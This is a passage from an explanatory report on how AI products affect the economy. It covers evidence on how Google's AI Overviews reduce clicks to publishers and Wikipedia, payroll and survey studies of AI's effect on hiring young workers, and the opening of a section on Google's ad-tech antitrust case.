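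The purpose of the search also mattered. Hiding an Overview added 0.26 clicks when people were looking for information, which was the case in 71 percent of searches. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect when people were trying to reach a particular site or buy something, but they had fewer of those searches to analyze. Readers who type a newspaper's name into Google presumably still reach its site, while those who search for the result of last night's council vote may not.

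An Overview reduced clicks to websites by about 0.32 per search among participants older than 37 and by 0.18 among the others. The reduction was 0.28 among people who were comfortable with AI tools and 0.15 among those who were less so. Agarwal and Sen tested five such differences, and these two only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so they are weak evidence. If they are real, newspapers with older readers stand to lose more traffic, and the effect may grow as more people get used to AI.

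In *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had a smaller sample than the roughly 1,500 people they had aimed for in their preregistered plan. They had calculated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks, so the shortfall hardly affects the main result, though it makes the results for subgroups less certain.

### How much the average search loses

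The 39.8 percent applies only to searches that trigger an Overview, which made up 41 percent of the total. Over all searches, the average loss is

0.41 × (0.62 − 0.37) ≈ 0.10 clicks per search

People who saw Google as usual made 0.53 organic clicks per search. Without AI Overviews they would have made about 0.63, so Overviews reduced organic clicks by about 16 percent overall.

This is the better figure to compare with the declines publishers report. Chartbeat's customers lost 40 percent of their visits from Google Search in the year to July 2026. A 16 percent loss would explain less than half of that decline, even if no Overviews had existed in July 2025. Overviews could explain all of it only if nearly every search that used to lead to a publisher had started showing one during the year. Some of the remainder may come from AI Mode, from people asking chatbots instead, or from changes in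 how Google ranks news sites.

Phones could also account for some of it. The experiment covered only desktop computers, and Chapekis and colleagues note that on a phone an Overview may show no sources until the user taps to see more. The effect on phones could well be larger, but neither study measured it separately.

The average loss also depends on how often Google shows Overviews. If the share of searches with Overviews rose from 41 to 60 percent, the loss would rise to 0.15 clicks per search, assuming Overviews reduced clicks on the additional searches by the same average amount as on the current ones.

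Overviews could make up for some of the lost clicks if they led people to search more. Agarwal and Sen found no significant change in the number of searches, but their estimate is imprecise. In the April draft, people who saw Overviews made 98 searches in two weeks and people who didn't made 93. Given the margin of error, the effect of Overviews could be anywhere from 12 fewer searches to 22 more.

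Total clicks are more informative because they include clicks from any extra searches people made. Over the two weeks, the average person made 16 organic clicks from searches with an Overview, compared with 23.5 when the extension hid it. Clicks from all other searches were about 35 in one group and 37 in the other, with a margin of error of nearly eight. So websites very probably lost visits from the affected searches, but the experiment is too small to rule out that they regained some from other searches.

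Two weeks may also be too short to reveal a change in how much people search. The participants had been able to use Overviews for more than a year and a half. If that had led them to ask Google more questions, they might have kept the habit while Overviews were hidden.

### Google's reply

Google disputes that its AI features have reduced traffic much. A year before the Chartbeat figures above, Reid (2025), who runs Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total organic clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable year-over-year" and that the clicks had become more valuable. The technology news site 9to5Google noted that Google gave no specific internal figures. Google had already dismissed Pew's results, saying they came from "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset."

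Total clicks can stay stable without contradicting the experiment. If Overviews reduce clicks per search by 16 percent, a 19 percent rise in searches would cancel the loss. It would still be unclear how many of the additional searches happened because of Overviews.

A stable total could also hide a shift from one kind of website to another. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade group for publishers, covering eight weeks in mid-2025. The median publisher's visits from Google Search were 10 percent lower than a year earlier, and twice as many publishers reported a fall as a rise. The trade group and Google both have an interest in the answer. The trade group can only survey its members, but Google could largely settle the question by publishing its clicks by type of website.

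Google's point about quality is easier to check. If Overviews mostly prevent pointless clicks, hiding them should bring back many short visits that end with the back button. Agarwal and Sen measured how often people returned to the results page, how often they left a site within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. None of these differed significantly between the groups, so the clicks that Overviews prevented seem to have been about as good as the others.

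The extension could not track purchases, however, and Sen told Seufert that Google might be measuring something that happens later in a visit. For a newspaper, the equivalent of a purchase would be a subscription. Links inside the Overviews might send publishers better visitors, but Agarwal and Sen wrote in ProMarket that these links account for only about 8 percent of all clicks.

### What users gained

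Whether the lost visits are a harm depends partly on whether users benefited. At the end of the two weeks, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google at about 4 out of 5. The two groups also gave nearly the same ratings for the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews divert traffic without measurably improving the experience of searching.

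The survey is good evidence against a large benefit to each user, but it would miss a small one. Overviews spared the average participant seven or eight clicks in two weeks. If each visit would have taken a minute, that is less than eight minutes saved, and few people would remember it when filling in a questionnaire. Agarwal told Seufert much the same thing. Across a billion users, however, eight minutes a fortnight adds up to a lot of time.

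The survey did detect dislike of AI Mode. Participants who had to use it rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower than those who saw Google as usual. They also made fewer organic clicks per search (0.36 versus 0.53), even though Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search.

These results are much less reliable than the main ones because many people in the AI Mode group left. Some uninstalled the extension, and others used a trick that forces Google to show a plain page of links. The people who stayed probably disliked AI Mode less than those who left, so satisfaction may have fallen more than the results show. The effect on clicks is harder to guess, but people who wanted links had the most reason to leave, and their absence would make AI Mode look worse for websites than it is.

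### Wikipedia before and after the launch

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, studied what happened to Wikipedia's search traffic when Overviews first arrived, which an experiment in 2026 cannot show. Wikipedia publishes how many visits each article receives from search engines every month. Google made Overviews a standard part of Search in the United States in May 2024 but did not start introducing them in the European Union until 2025. About 40 percent of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States, while more than three-quarters of the German edition's comes from Germany and a similar share of the French edition's comes from France.

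Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan therefore compared English articles with their German and French versions from December 2023 to December 2024, using about 500,000 pairs for German and 530,000 for French. As a check, they also compared English with Japanese up to July 2024, just before Overviews reached Japan. The figures below are average monthly search visits per article.

| Comparison | Edition | Before May 2024 | From May 2024 | Change |
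| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| | German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| French | English | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| | French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |
| Japanese | English | 5,836 | 4,947 | −15.2% |
| | Japanese | 926 | 941 | +1.5% |

Search visits also fell in German and French, so most of the English fall probably had nothing to do with Overviews. The estimated effect of Overviews depends on whether one compares visits or percentages. The average English article lost 663 visits and its German version lost 68, a difference of 595 visits, or about 14 percent of the English total. But the English edition started with nearly seven times as many visits, so there is no reason to expect the same cause to remove the same number from each. If English had fallen by the same 10.8 percent as German, it would have lost 458 visits. That leaves 205 lost visits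 that could be due to Overviews, about 5 percent of what the English article would otherwise have received.

The study uses percentages. Its model is

expected visits = exp(article + month + β × English × after)

As in the Craigslist equation, the first two terms remove lasting differences and anything that affects both languages at once. The last term applies only to the English edition from May 2024. Because the terms are added inside an exponential, β describes a proportional change. With German as the comparison, β is −0.0561 and exp(−0.0561) is 0.9455, so English traffic fell by 5.45 percent relative to German. Relative to French, it fell by 4.82 percent. Both figures can be reproduced from the table by dividing the English edition's after-to-before ratio by the other edition's.

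An earlier version of the study reported a much larger fall, of about 15 percent. The newer estimate supersedes that figure, but *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) still cites it. The older figure is close to what subtracting visits gives here, though it refers to all page views, not only visits from search.

The estimate is still less certain than its two decimal places suggest. The Japanese comparison gives a fall of 16.5 percent, more than three times as large. The English edition did about the same in all three comparisons, so the difference comes from the other languages. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan reasonably give German and French more weight because readers of those editions resemble American readers more, but the size of the effect then depends heavily on a judgment about which readers make a good comparison.

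School holidays might explain part of the difference. Many people use Wikipedia for schoolwork, and most Japanese pupils are in class until late July, when American schools have been closed for weeks. The model removes only the seasonal changes that two languages share. The researchers could have checked whether English normally falls further than German at that time of year if they had data from May to December 2023, but their data begin in December 2023.

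They test whether the languages were already drifting apart. They found no significant trend in the five months before the launch, and no significant effect when they repeated the analysis with an imaginary launch in March 2024. They also calculate how much drift would undo the result. The estimate stays below zero if the gap between English and German can shift each month by up to 40 percent of its largest monthly shift before the launch. For French the limit is 35 percent. If the gap could shift by the full amount every month, the data would no longer rule out an effect of zero. This is a demanding test because such shifts could add up over eight months, so failing it doesn't refute the result.

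The result also depends on the most popular articles. Median monthly visits fell by 14 percent in English and 13 percent in German. In the French comparison, the median fell by 15 percent in English and 18 percent in French, so the typical English article lost a slightly smaller share of its visits than its French version. Comparing medians is crude, but it suggests that the loss was concentrated in widely read articles, whose traffic also reacts most to elections, films and sporting events.

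Agarwal and Sen raise a general objection to the Wikipedia design, which is that something else in May 2024 may have affected English readers more. One candidate is OpenAI's announcement, two days before Overviews launched, that it would give free ChatGPT users a much better model. This would affect the comparison only if English speakers took up the new model faster than German and French speakers did, which is plausible but unproven.

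The Wikipedia study and the experiment agree fairly well, given how differently they were done. The 5 percent fall on Wikipedia and the 40 percent fall in the experiment measure different things, and the experiment's comparable figure is the 16 percent loss over all searches. If the whole effect on Wikipedia came from the 40 percent of its traffic that is American, search visits from the United States fell by about 13 percent. That is probably too high, because Overviews reached Britain, India and several other countries in August 2024 and more than 100 countries within the following months. On the other hand, Google was showing Overviews on fewer searches in 2024, which would have made the fall smaller.

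### Why Reddit gained

Some websites may have benefited from Overviews. Zhang and colleagues studied Reddit, which has more than 100,000 discussion communities. Google excludes sexually explicit communities from Overviews but not from ordinary search results, so they can serve as a comparison group. After Overviews spread to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose by 12 percent relative to the explicit ones.

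Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what people look for on Reddit. An Overview can give the capital of France, but someone curious about living in Paris may see a discussion quoted there and go on to read all of it. The increase in comments was 2.3 times as large in communities built around opinions and experiences as in factual ones. This difference disappeared after Google introduced AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page.

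This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because it measures comments rather than visits, American users had already had Overviews for three months by August 2024, and Google changed its rankings that month. Reddit is also unusual. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that it has a data-sharing agreement with Google and is one of the sources that Overviews cite most often. But Wikipedia lost visits despite also being among the most cited sources, so frequent citation alone doesn't prevent a site from losing traffic.

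Local newspapers publish both kinds of material. A reader who wants to know whether the council raised parking charges needs one sentence, which an Overview can supply. A long investigation or a well-liked columnist is harder to replace. If that distinction holds for news, Overviews will most reduce visits to routine reports of public meetings, the coverage through which reporters monitored local government in places like Bell. Neither the experiment nor the Wikipedia study tests this.

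### From lost visits to lost income

Neither study measures what the lost visits cost anyone. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that Overviews reduce search visits to English Wikipedia by about 100 million a month. Wikipedia carries no ads, so they calculate what a site with ads would lose from the same drop. They assume that each page has about five ad spaces, that 75 to 90 percent of them are sold, and that the publisher keeps 70 percent of the revenue. At typical ad prices, the publisher would earn $9 to $31 per thousand page views, so losing 100 million visits a month would cost it $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month.

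The same prices give a rough idea of how much a local paper could lose. Suppose its site gets 10,000 page views a day, the upper end of what Chartbeat calls a small publisher, and 30 percent of them come from search. That is about 1.1 million search views a year. Losing 16 percent of them, or 175,000 views, would cut annual advertising revenue by $1,600 to $5,400. Losing all of them would cut it by $10,000 to $34,000, which is less than a full-time reporter usually costs.

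So lost advertising on search visits is unlikely, by itself, to make a small paper cut its council reporter. Craigslist was a much bigger threat because newspapers earned so much from classified ads. Lost subscriptions could change this conclusion. If one in a thousand of the missing visitors would have bought a $100 subscription, the paper would lose another $17,500 a year (the subscription rate and price are invented). The share of search visitors who subscribe is therefore one of the most useful things a publisher could measure, but neither study has data on it.

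Large publishers have more to lose in total and more ways to respond. At a company as sensitive to traffic as Business Insider, a 16 percent fall in search visits might well lead to job cuts. Showing that link would require the company's accounts, since an experiment on users only measures behavior up to the click.

### When everyone has the product

An experiment on 770 people also leaves out how publishers respond, which is part of the market-wide effect. Publishers may lose more traffic if they add paywalls or block AI crawlers, and they may regain some through newsletters.

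The experiment also holds rival products fixed. It compares Google with Overviews to Google without them, among people who had already said that Google was their main search engine. If Google had never launched Overviews, some of its users might have moved to ChatGPT, which sends publishers very few readers. So even if the experiment correctly measures how an Overview affects a search, it could overstate how many visits publishers would have kept without Overviews.

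Search habits may change too. Sen told Seufert that people might learn to scroll past Overviews, which would reduce the loss of traffic, or that search might turn into something like AI Mode, which would increase it. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research suggesting that people contribute more to Wikipedia when more people read it. Fewer visits could therefore lead to poorer articles and eventually poorer Overviews, but their study ends after eight months and doesn't look for this.

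The Wikipedia study comes closer to measuring the market-wide effect, because a whole country got Overviews at once. But Wikipedia has no advertisers to lose and doesn't pay its contributors, so the study can't show how a newspaper would adapt. British publishers that use a new right to opt out of Overviews won't provide a clean comparison either, because Google can still put an Overview written from other sites above their links.

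Google could get much closer to an answer by switching off Overviews in randomly chosen regions for a year or two and tracking local publishers there. Users in those regions would lose some convenience, and Google has little reason to volunteer. Even that trial would probably miss part of the effect, because publishers who knew Overviews were coming back might be slow to hire reporters.

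## Estimating AI's effect on entry-level jobs without an experiment

ChatGPT became available to employers across the United States at once in November 2022, so economists who study AI and jobs have no staggered launch to use. They also can't run an experiment like the one that hid AI Overviews, because they can't take ChatGPT away from half of employers to see whether those employers hire more beginners. Most of them compare occupations instead. If AI reduces hiring, employment should weaken most in jobs where AI can do much of the work, just as Craigslist did the most harm to newspapers that relied on classified ads.

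### How an exposure score works

An exposure score rates how far current AI can do the tasks of a job. For a widely used one, published in *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Eloundou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 rate task descriptions from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and checked its ratings against human ones. A task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need additional software to do so. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, of which four count in full, four count half and two don't count. Its score is (4 + 0.5 × 4)/10, or 0.6. Software developers and customer service representatives score high, and home health aides score low.

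This score doesn't measure whether anyone uses AI in the job. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) propose one that does in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a report from Anthropic. They count a task only if people use Claude for it at work often enough, and they give full weight to uses that automate the task and half weight to uses where a person works alongside the model. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now has its own classification, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026).

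Many occupations rank differently on AI exposure than on actual AI use, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. Yin, Vu and Persico found that exposure scores produced by language models also change substantially depending on which model does the rating, as described in Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*. A result that appears with only one score is therefore weak evidence.

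### The payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) matches occupations' AI exposure scores to records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. It follows the same firms monthly from January 2021, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure and tracks employment in each fifth by age. The first version appeared in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, and the August 2026 revision has data to June 2026.

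The revision finds no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in other jobs (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

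Most of the missing young workers were never hired. The separation rate, the share of workers leaving their jobs, fell at least as much among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. If firms had been replacing young staff with AI, the rate should have risen in the most exposed occupations. Payroll records can reveal a drop in hiring, which layoff notices miss.

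Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider how people use AI their most direct evidence on the mechanism. Anthropic's usage data separate conversations in which Claude does a task for someone from those in which it helps them do it. Young people's employment fell about 10 percentage points further for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's use of the first kind. More use of the second kind made no significant difference. The fall was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most, though those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms.

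Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13 percent under five alternative exposure scores. The size of the fall depends more on how the economists handle missing job titles, which affect about 30 percent of the sample. Where they can, they fill these gaps from the same worker's earlier or later records. Employment in the most exposed fifth is then 12 percent below its November 2022 level, compared with 8 percent if they leave the gaps unfilled.

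The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the main results every month on a public dashboard, using data from about 25,000 firms. The dashboard divides occupations into fifths by AI exposure, with equal numbers of occupations, not workers, in each. The most exposed fifth has 38 percent of the sample's employment and the least exposed only 6 percent, so comparisons between them depend on a fairly small group of workers in the least exposed occupations.

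### What happens to the estimate after adjustment

The 19 percent is an unadjusted ratio of two growth rates. Earlier versions of the study led with a regression that compared jobs within the same firm, and reported a relative decline of 13 percent with data to July 2025. Comparing that figure with the 19 percent exaggerates how much the gap has grown. The unadjusted gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it widened by four points in a year.

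Comparing workers within the same firm is useful because workers exposed to AI may happen to work for struggling employers. For example, a consultancy that loses its biggest client may stop hiring young analysts for reasons unrelated to AI. The unadjusted gap between more and less exposed workers includes that drop in hiring. A regression that controls for firm-wide changes each month excludes it, provided the firm cut back equally on every kind of job.

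In the August 2026 revision, the decline within firms is about 7 percent in the most exposed fifth and 11 percent in the next. Under the first version's stricter sample rules, the revised estimate for the most exposed fifth is 5 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, down from 11 percent in the first version. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the difference to improvements in how they match and fill in occupation codes. Over the year, the unadjusted gap widened, while one of the main adjusted estimates became smaller and less certain.

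### Why a gap is not a count of lost jobs

In November 2022, about 57 of every 100 young workers in the payroll sample were in the two fifths most exposed to AI. The table applies the two growth rates to these workers.

| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026, had exposed jobs kept pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two most exposed fifths | 57 | 50.7 | 62.7 |
| Other three fifths | 43 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
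| All | 100 | 98.0 | 110.0 |

The estimate of jobs lost to AI depends on how much young people's employment would have grown without it. Their employment fell by two for every 100 young workers, so if it would otherwise have stayed flat, the loss is two. If it would have grown by 6 percent, like employment in the sample as a whole, the loss is eight. Treating the whole gap as lost jobs gives a loss of 12, which assumes growth of 10 percent.

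The first figure can be badly wrong because displaced workers may join the comparison group. Each worker who moves widens the gap twice, by leaving one group and joining the other. Suppose six of the 57 had taken less exposed jobs and nothing else had changed. Exposed employment would fall to 51 and other employment would rise to 49, so the gap would be 1 − (51/57)/(49/43), or 21 percent. That is larger than the real gap, even though everyone would still have a job.

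Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked how often workers in their sample switch between exposure groups and found no meaningful change. This check misses graduates who take a job in a shop because nobody is hiring junior analysts, since they never switched occupations. It also misses those who join a firm outside the sample. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, has some evidence that this happens. Among new graduates from the college majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Those who moved still had jobs, but they may have lost pay and perhaps training.

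Public survey data show that a gap can open without a fall in employment in exposed jobs. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate. The figures below compare the average for July 2025 to September 2026 with the average for January to October 2022.

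| Age | Most exposed fifth of occupations | Other occupations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22–25 | +0.2% | +8.2% |
| 30–49 | +9.0% | +3.7% |

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell 7 percent relative to other young workers, while employment of older workers in exposed jobs rose 5 percent relative to other older workers. The combined result is a 12 percent relative decline for the young, about two-fifths of which comes from older workers' gains. The number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed. The share of all 22- to 25-year-olds with a job was 72.3 percent in the first period and 72.0 percent in the second.

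The gap between the two groups can also understate the damage. If laid-off workers spend less and shops then hire fewer young people, the gap does not include any fall that both groups share.

### Rival explanations

Jobs exposed to AI differ from other jobs in many ways. They pay more, more of them require a degree, and more of their tasks can be done at home, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for several of these differences. The table shows the change in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs relative to the least exposed fifth, among firms that had been in the data since 2018.

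| Adjustment for | Gap in percentage points | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Rising interest rates could also explain the gap, because expensive borrowing discourages hiring and US rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) argues against this explanation. It finds that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be less exposed to AI, and that adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap almost unchanged. But the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020, doesn't separate young workers from older ones, and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it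 could miss a slowdown in office hiring. Stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

Technology firms' heavy hiring during the pandemic and later cutbacks seem to explain little of the estimated decline in young workers' employment. Leaving out all computer occupations barely changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. A broader boom across exposed jobs doesn't seem to explain it either, because a simple return to normal should have stopped at the old level. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, and the relative decline then continued for about another 17 points.

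**Remote work.** Beginners may learn less from colleagues who work at home, which would make firms less keen to hire them. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that AI exposure largely stopped predicting a fall in junior hiring once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same regression on the payroll data and got the opposite result. The junior share of new hires fell by 1.5 percentage points between 2019 and 2025 in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI, and remote work did not predict a fall.

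That reply is weaker than it looks, because the same regression finds that the junior share in exposed jobs was 0.6 points lower in 2018 than in 2019, a difference that generative AI can't have caused. The two teams also define a junior worker differently, one by the seniority of the role and the other by age. Until someone explains why the datasets disagree, remote work remains a serious alternative explanation.

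**Education.** Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap from 18 points to 9, which is about 1.7 times its standard error. Graduates who spent part of their education in pandemic lockdowns may be less well prepared, which would hurt jobs that require degrees even without AI. But AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, so this adjustment may also remove part of AI's own effect. The data can't easily separate the two explanations, because graduates make up at most 35 percent of workers in every occupation in the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, which seems fair for this sample, though chance error widens it considerably.

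**Timing.** The unadjusted gap began to open soon after ChatGPT's release, before many firms could have reorganised their work around it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this, and think other factors caused at least part of the early fall. In their comparison within firms, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. The gap appears even later in the household survey, where Meng and Chen find almost none on average up to June 2025, and then the 12 percent described above. A late start fits an effect of AI better than an early one, since the tools had improved and spread by then, but the start dates in the two datasets differ by more than a year, so it is unclear when the change began.

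Meng and Chen add another reason for doubt by looking at earlier downturns. They used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, government statistics on private employers, for the 21 states whose data go back to 2000, and classified industries by their current exposure to AI.

| Period | Ages 22–24, exposed industries | Ages 35–44, exposed industries | Relative decline of the young |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
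| 2000 to early 2004 | −10% | −7% | −15% |
| 2007 to early 2011 | −23% | −7% | −18% |
| 2022 to end of 2025 | −13% | +2% | −16% |

The last column compares younger workers in exposed industries with those in other industries, then subtracts the same comparison for older workers. Two recessions unrelated to generative AI produced about the same relative decline as the recent period. A slow job market hurts people trying to enter it more than people who already have a job, and this difference is apparently larger in exposed industries.

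There was no recession between 2022 and 2025, though. In three-year periods without one, the relative change was usually between −8 and +9 percent, so the recent decline is unusual for such a period. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in both earlier downturns, but their employment rose during the recent decline. That difference is consistent with a technology that replaces beginners and helps experienced staff, but the rise is small enough to be chance.

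### Studies that find little or no effect

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* summarises a 2025 report with the Budget Lab at Yale, which found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A separate Budget Lab analysis, described by Equitable Growth, found no evidence that language models were affecting US employment or wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) among the studies that found no widespread decline in jobs exposed to AI.

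These results are compatible with the payroll study, which finds no widespread decline either. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of the dashboard's sample in November 2022. If 57 percent of them were in exposed jobs and 11 percent of those jobs disappeared, total employment would fall by about half a percent. A drop that small would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in a study of the whole workforce.

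Studies of young workers alone can miss real declines because surveys interview few of them in each occupation. For November 2022 to June 2025, Meng and Chen calculate that their survey data had an 80 percent chance of detecting a relative decline only if it was about 11 percent or more. They would have missed a true decline of 8 percent nearly half the time. Their estimate of a 2 percent decline over those months is therefore weak evidence of no effect.

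A larger survey, the American Community Survey, gives more reason to doubt the size of the payroll gap. Between 2022 and 2024, it shows young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth falling by only 2 percentage points relative to the least exposed, with a margin of error of about three points, while the payroll data show a fall of 13 points. The two sources have similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, both above 20 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of the difference, but the 19 percent figure probably overstates the national gap.

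The evidence from unemployment figures is also mixed. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially for young workers. This is because people take longer to find a job, not because more of them lose one, which matches the payroll study. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. However, they compared 2026 with the previous four years. If AI had already reduced hiring in 2024 and 2025, those years would make a poor baseline. They also found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

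The most informative null result comes from Denmark, because the study measured which workers use AI instead of which workers could. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to employment records. Most employers encouraged chatbot use. The difference-in-differences estimates were "precise zeros," so a small sample doesn't explain the null result. According to Meng and Chen, a later version of the paper also finds no link between adoption and a decline in early-career jobs.

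Denmark may differ from the United States, and the surveys ended in 2024, about when the decline within American firms first became significant. The method would also miss a slowdown that affected both adopters and non-adopters. American studies of adoption have mixed results. Meng and Chen mention one in which firms that adopted AI slowed their junior hiring, and another in which adopting GitHub's Copilot coding assistant was associated with hiring more entry-level software engineers. Firms choose whether to adopt, and a growing firm may be more likely both to buy new tools and to hire.

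There is fairly good evidence that young people's access to AI-exposed jobs has really changed, since the change appears in payroll records, government employment statistics and, more weakly, the household survey. The evidence that AI caused it is not as good. AI quite plausibly explains part of the change since 2024, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

### Fewer beginners now, fewer experts later

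Even if every displaced beginner found other work, institutions could suffer later, because people learn to do senior jobs by working in entry-level ones. Economists have long described many large employers as having "ports of entry," junior posts where the employer tests and trains people it may later promote. If firms give junior tasks to AI, they save money now but may have nobody to promote in ten years.

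Each employer has limited reason to prevent the loss of entry-level jobs, because a firm that trains a programmer pays the whole cost and a rival can then hire the programmer away. This is an externality, and it doesn't work only through prices if it leads to a shortage of skill that no employer can quickly buy. A public agency that pays less than private firms would presumably face the shortage first.

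Hiring fewer beginners now does not necessarily mean fewer experienced workers later. Suppose, with invented figures, that employers train 100 programmers a year and half of them are still in the occupation ten years later. If employers train 19 percent fewer and half still stay, there are about 40 experienced programmers instead of 50. But scarcity should raise senior pay, and if that persuades 62 percent to stay, there are still about 50. AI tools might also help beginners learn faster, or do enough senior work that employers need fewer experts.

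Studies so far find that hiring of young people into jobs exposed to AI has slowed, while older workers in those jobs are doing well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. This suggests that such knowledge is still valuable, and beginners can't acquire it if they are never hired. None of these studies measures training or promotion, and none shows that an institution has yet run short of skilled staff.

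The recessions of 2001 and 2008 offer a partial test of whether losing entry-level jobs leads to a shortage of experienced workers. Young people's employment in these industries fell by a similar relative amount then, and those who missed out are now well into their careers. The concern would be much stronger if the same industries had unusually few experienced workers ten years later, and weaker if they had caught up. The test is only partial because recessions end, while the tasks that AI takes over may not come back.

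Economists can also follow recent cohorts without waiting for a shortage. In Meng and Chen's survey data, the relative decline is 12 percent at ages 22 to 25, 8 percent at 26 to 29 and about zero at 30 to 34. If people are only starting later, each cohort should catch up as it ages, and the gap should stay among the youngest workers. If they are permanently set back, the gap should appear among workers in their early thirties by about 2031.

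### Data that would separate the explanations

To settle the dispute, economists need to know what particular employers did and what happened to the people those employers didn't hire. Better exposure scores won't settle it, because economists would still be comparing jobs that differ in many other ways.

| Data | What they would help to separate |
| --- | --- |
| Each employer's use of AI, recorded before it decides whom to hire | AI from a general slowdown in hiring |
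| Each employer's remote-work policy over the same years | AI from remote work |
| New posts, unfilled departures and dismissals, by age and occupation | A hiring freeze from faster turnover |
| Individual careers across all employers, starting at graduation | Lost jobs from moves into other jobs |
| Training and promotions for each year's new hires | A late start from a lasting loss of skill |

Meng and Chen call for employer records of recruitment, replacement and separation, linked to AI use. The ADP data can't supply that link because the firms are anonymous. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal would be frequent records of everyone's employment, with ages and occupations. Denmark already links surveys of AI use to employment records, so repeating the surveys every year would be a comparatively cheap way to check whether the estimated effects stay at zero.

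## Proving in court that a company caused the harm

A newspaper that wants a technology company to pay for its losses has to show that its market changed, that the company's product caused the change, and that the company broke the law in causing it. Economists can help with the first two, but the third depends on what the law forbids, and companies can do a lot of damage lawfully. For example, Craigslist took classified ads from newspapers by offering a cheaper service, which competition law is meant to encourage.

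A court can also find that a company broke the law and hurt publishers without anyone knowing how much the publishers lost. This is roughly what happened in *United States v. Google*, a case about the technology that sells ads on websites.

### How a website sells an ad

When a reader opens an article, software usually picks the ads beside it while the page loads. The publisher's ad server tracks the empty spaces and offers them for sale. An ad exchange then auctions them to advertisers, who bid through buying tools, and keeps a fee from the winning bid. Google owns the dominant ad server, DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), and a large exchange, AdX. It also owns Google Ads, a buying tool that many advertisers use.

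AdX's fee was about 20 percent. If an advertiser bid $10 for a thousand views, AdX kept $2 and the publisher got $8. A rival exchange that charged 10 percent would have passed on $9 from the same bid, but publishers that switched to it would have lost most of Google's advertisers. According to a complaint by the advertising company Teads, as summarised by PPC Land, roughly 90 percent of Google Ads demand goes only through AdX. A publisher that wanted AdX's bids in real time also had to use DFP as its ad server.

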